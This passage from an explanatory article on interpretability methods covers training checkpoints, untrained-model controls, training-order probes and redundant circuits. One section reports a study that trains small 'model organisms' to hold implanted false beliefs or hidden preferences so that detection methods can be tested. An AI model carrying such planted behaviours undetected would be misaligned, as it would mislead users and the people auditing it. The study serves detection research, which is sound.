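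In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra cites the improvement in accuracy as a warning against assuming that a network needs to do everything it does. But accuracy improved in only one of the three networks that Leavitt and Morcos tested. In a second, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In the third, a fivefold reduction lowered it by half a point. The results support the more cautious claim that these networks learn much more selectivity than they need.

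In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why the neurons develop at all. They trained ResNet-50, a larger image network, for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, fell over the next few and then settled at a lower level. Ablating the most selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later. The researchers conclude that the selective neurons in the finished network are vestigial.

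They tested this conclusion by introducing a very strong penalty at different times in training. When the penalty began at the start, the network's final accuracy was clearly lower. When it began after any of the first five epochs, accuracy was almost unaffected. This is causal evidence that strong suppression does more harm at the start of training, and they could not have obtained it by studying only the finished network.

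It is weaker evidence that the network needs the selective neurons early on. A penalty one-twentieth as strong made little difference even when applied from the start, and networks slowly recovered if the researchers removed the strong penalty after a few epochs. The strong penalty might also interfere with early learning in other ways, since it restricts how every neuron in those layers can respond. Ranadive and colleagues say it is still unclear how early selectivity helps.

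Ablating neurons in the finished ResNet-50 was enough to show where selectivity mattered. In the early and middle layers, ablating the most selective neurons did less damage than ablating random ones, while in the last group of layers it did more. Checkpoints from training helped explain why selectivity existed in layers where it did not matter.

Ranadive and colleagues acknowledge that these results may not apply to language models. Structures that form early in training are also not necessarily vestigial. For example, the bigram subnetworks in Pythia form early, but the finished models perform very badly without them.

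### Changing when a structure forms

The clearest case in language comes from a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In Quanta Magazine, Saphra describes how the model developed a type of internal structure related to grammar and immediately afterwards improved rapidly on some difficult grammar tests. She argues that if a structure supports an ability, the two should arise together.

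That timing is still only a correlation. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), Chen and colleagues tested whether the link was causal by suppressing the structure during training, which changed when it formed. According to Biderman and colleagues, this confirmed that the structure causes the later grammatical improvement.

Suppose, for example, that the structure normally appears at step 20,000 and the grammatical improvement at step 25,000. Something else, such as the learning-rate schedule, might cause both. If researchers hold the structure back until step 40,000 and the improvement still comes at step 25,000, the structure was not necessary for it. If the improvement instead comes at about step 45,000, the structure probably contributes to it. Researchers could also suppress an unrelated attention pattern equally strongly as a control, because any such penalty might slow learning.

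Researchers had already linked attention to grammar by studying finished models. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite correlational and causal evidence from 2019, much of it from BERT, a masked language model. Intervening on a finished model can show that it uses an attention head to process grammar, but not whether the model would have learned to do so some other way without that head.

### Features in models that have learned nothing

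A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list, much as the crosscoders discussed earlier do for many checkpoints at once. To work out what thousands of features represent, researchers often have a language model describe each one, then test how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), by Heap and colleagues, states its result in its title. A high score on such a metric is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Biderman and colleagues note that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to an output, can also look plausible for untrained networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some early probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings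 than from trained ones.

The structure of the input may explain part of this. Even in a random network, the token "cat" always has the same starting vector, so a feature can respond to "cat" without any learning. Ge and colleagues found such features in Pythia's starting weights, and Chang and Bergen found a bigram subnetwork in a random network.

To interpret these results, researchers need an untrained control more than a full training history, as they do with probes. They can compare the finished model with its starting weights, which are a single checkpoint, or with freshly randomised weights, which require no saved checkpoints. This comparison can show that a method finds features even in a model that has learned nothing, but not when a real feature formed or what it developed from.

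### The same behaviour from different training

When two models behave alike but were trained differently, it may be much harder to work out what one has learned than what the other has. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Model Organism Lottery* using model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a particular behaviour so that they can test whether interpretability methods find it. They built 61 from two open models with about 1 billion parameters each. The trained behaviours were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

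The researchers used seven training methods. One modified part of the data from OLMo's original preference training (DPO). The other six added the behaviour afterwards, using preference training, example conversations or documents, each with and without unrelated text. Because a stronger behaviour might be easier to detect, the researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, usually within 6 percentage points.

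One method they tested was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from unrelated prompts, it helped identify the correct behaviour 41.1 per cent of the time on average. The researchers also trained "student" models on the outputs of the models they were studying. The average was only 16.3 per cent for the students, although they showed the behaviours about as often as their teachers. The students' behaviours may be harder to identify because the students learned from a teacher's ordinary responses, whereas the teachers often learned from text in an unnatural style.

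The ranking of training methods varied between behaviours and between the two base models. Models trained by modifying OLMo's original data were often among the hardest to read, while adding unrelated text had no consistent effect. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference to most scores, though the researchers tested this only for the cake behaviour.

These results show that a method that works on one kind of model may not work on a model with a different history. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing interpretability methods on models trained in many different ways. The evidence concerns fine-tuning and harmless behaviours in small models, and the researchers expect behaviours acquired earlier in training to be harder to detect. The results do not show that an explanation of a finished model has to mention its history, because whatever makes one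 model easier to interpret is present in its weights.

The strongest results generally came from comparing a model's activations with those of the earlier version it had started from. This requires only one earlier checkpoint, but many deployed models have no obvious reference model that outsiders can use.

Developers could also train a model to be easier to explain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. A module between its transformer and its output layer represents human-readable concepts. Each logit is an exact sum of contributions, so a logit of 1.2 might consist of 0.7 from a concept for farewells, 0.4 from one for thanks and 0.1 from everything else.

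Steerling-8B's developer reports that the model scores within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. However, the model fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. The exact sum explains only the last step, because ordinary transformer layers still calculate how active each concept is.

### Traces of training order

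Finished models retain some information about their training. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov (2026) fine-tuned a model on six datasets, one after another, each containing about 2,600 entities that did not appear in the others. He then trained a probe on the finished model's activations. The probe classified entities it had not encountered as coming from the first or the last dataset with more than 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

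Telling the first dataset from the last may be much easier than recovering the full order, which would require telling apart adjacent datasets such as the third and fourth. The probe also needed labelled examples from a run whose order was already known, so the experiment does not show that someone could recover the order from an unfamiliar model. It does show that some differences between models' internal states reflect when they learned something. A researcher who found such a direction without knowing the training order might think it represented a property of the entities.

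A small model cannot retain its whole training history. A Pythia run divides about 146 million passages among 143,000 batches. If all the passages are different, recording each one's batch takes about 2.5 billion bits. The smallest Pythia model has 14 million weights, which hold fewer than 0.5 billion bits even at 32 bits each. Many different training orders must therefore lead to the same weights, and no analysis of those weights alone could determine which one was used.

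### Explaining predictions from the training task

Researchers can also explain some of a model's predictions without examining its weights or checkpoints. Training rewards a model for matching the frequencies of text, so they can predict that it will make more mistakes when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even in a task where likelihood should not matter.

McCoy and colleagues tested this prediction in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). One task was to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an improbable string of words. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the high-probability messages but only 13 per cent of the low-probability ones.

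In a 2024 follow-up, the researchers tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models on many tasks, especially uncommon versions of familiar ones, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable. Both models are now well out of date, so the size of the effect may be very different in current models.

This approach works on closed models and lets researchers predict a result before running the experiment. Biderman and colleagues consider such predictions essential to a scientific theory and rare in AI research. The approach also doesn't always require the original training data, since Michaelov and colleagues' regression fitted about equally well with word counts from a different corpus.

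Researchers can use the training task to predict a model's tendencies, but not the mechanisms that produce them. A model might favour "is my" over "is mine" because of a bias in its output layer, an attention head that copies common phrases, or both. The training task also cannot explain why two runs with the same data and loss give a rare word different probabilities. To answer these questions, researchers have to compare the models themselves.

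### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

More than one mechanism can produce the same behaviour, both across training runs and within a single model. Biderman and colleagues cite a study in which the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing a word's senses were in different layers depending on the random seed. Sparse autoencoders, which are used to analyse models, can also yield different features from the same model when they are trained from different random starting weights.

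Two parts of a single model may be able to do the same job. For example, a model might prefer "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" if at least one of two attention heads detects the plural subject.

| Head A | Head B | Model prefers |
|---|---|---|
| working | working | are |
| removed | working | are |
| working | removed | are |
| removed | removed | is |

A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that preserves the behaviour could report either head A or head B, and both answers would pass the test. Removing one head at a time would suggest that neither matters. Testing all four combinations of keeping or removing the two heads would show, without any information about training, that either head is enough. With 20 such heads, though, a researcher would have to test more than a million combinations.

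If head A formed at step 2,000 and head B at step 20,000, A must have been responsible for the behaviour in between. But either head would still be enough to produce the behaviour in the finished model, so the training history would not make one of them the correct explanation there. Saphra warns in Quanta Magazine that interventions at the end of training can mislead for a related reason. Switching off a neuron may ruin a model's French because the neuron interacts strongly with many other parts, even if it has no particular role in French.

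Comparing finished models from many training runs can help even without checkpoints. Saphra and her colleagues used random differences between runs to look for internal structures that correlate with particular ways of generalising. A correlation that holds across many seeds is less likely to be an accident of one model, but it doesn't establish that the structure causes the behaviour.

Explaining why finished models differ sometimes requires checkpoints from earlier in training. Saphra describes an earlier project in which fine-tuned text classifiers fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. Her team suspected that the runs had ended up in separate low-loss regions, but the clusters could also have been stages of the same process, with some runs further along. The team could not have distinguished between these explanations using only the finished models. By examining several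 checkpoints, it found that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely connected to it over time, while some others moved to the cluster that generalised better.

Such checks are often impossible, because so few developers release intermediate checkpoints.

### Matching the evidence to the question

The evidence researchers need depends on what they want to explain about a probability, such as the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

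| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Which components produce the probability in this model? | Interventions on the finished model |
| Does the model still need a particular structure? | Removing it, both alone and together with possible substitutes |
| Does a feature reflect learning? | The same method applied to a random model |
| When did a structure form? | Checkpoints from the run |
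| Did one structure help another to develop? | Training again with the first suppressed or delayed |
| Would another run give a similar probability in the same way? | Finished models from several seeds |
| What kinds of context should make "are" more likely? | The training task and statistics from a suitable corpus |
| Did a particular document raise the probability? | Influence estimates, checked by retraining without it |

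Saphra agrees that some claims can be supported without the model's training history, such as the claim that a neuron is active when the input has a certain property. She also accepts that observing training is not enough for causal claims, which require interventions.

Showing that a structure is vestigial takes several kinds of evidence. Ablation can show that the finished model does not need the structure, and checkpoints can show that it formed early. But the structure may still have been a side effect of training from the start. To find out whether it was ever useful, researchers have to intervene while it is forming.
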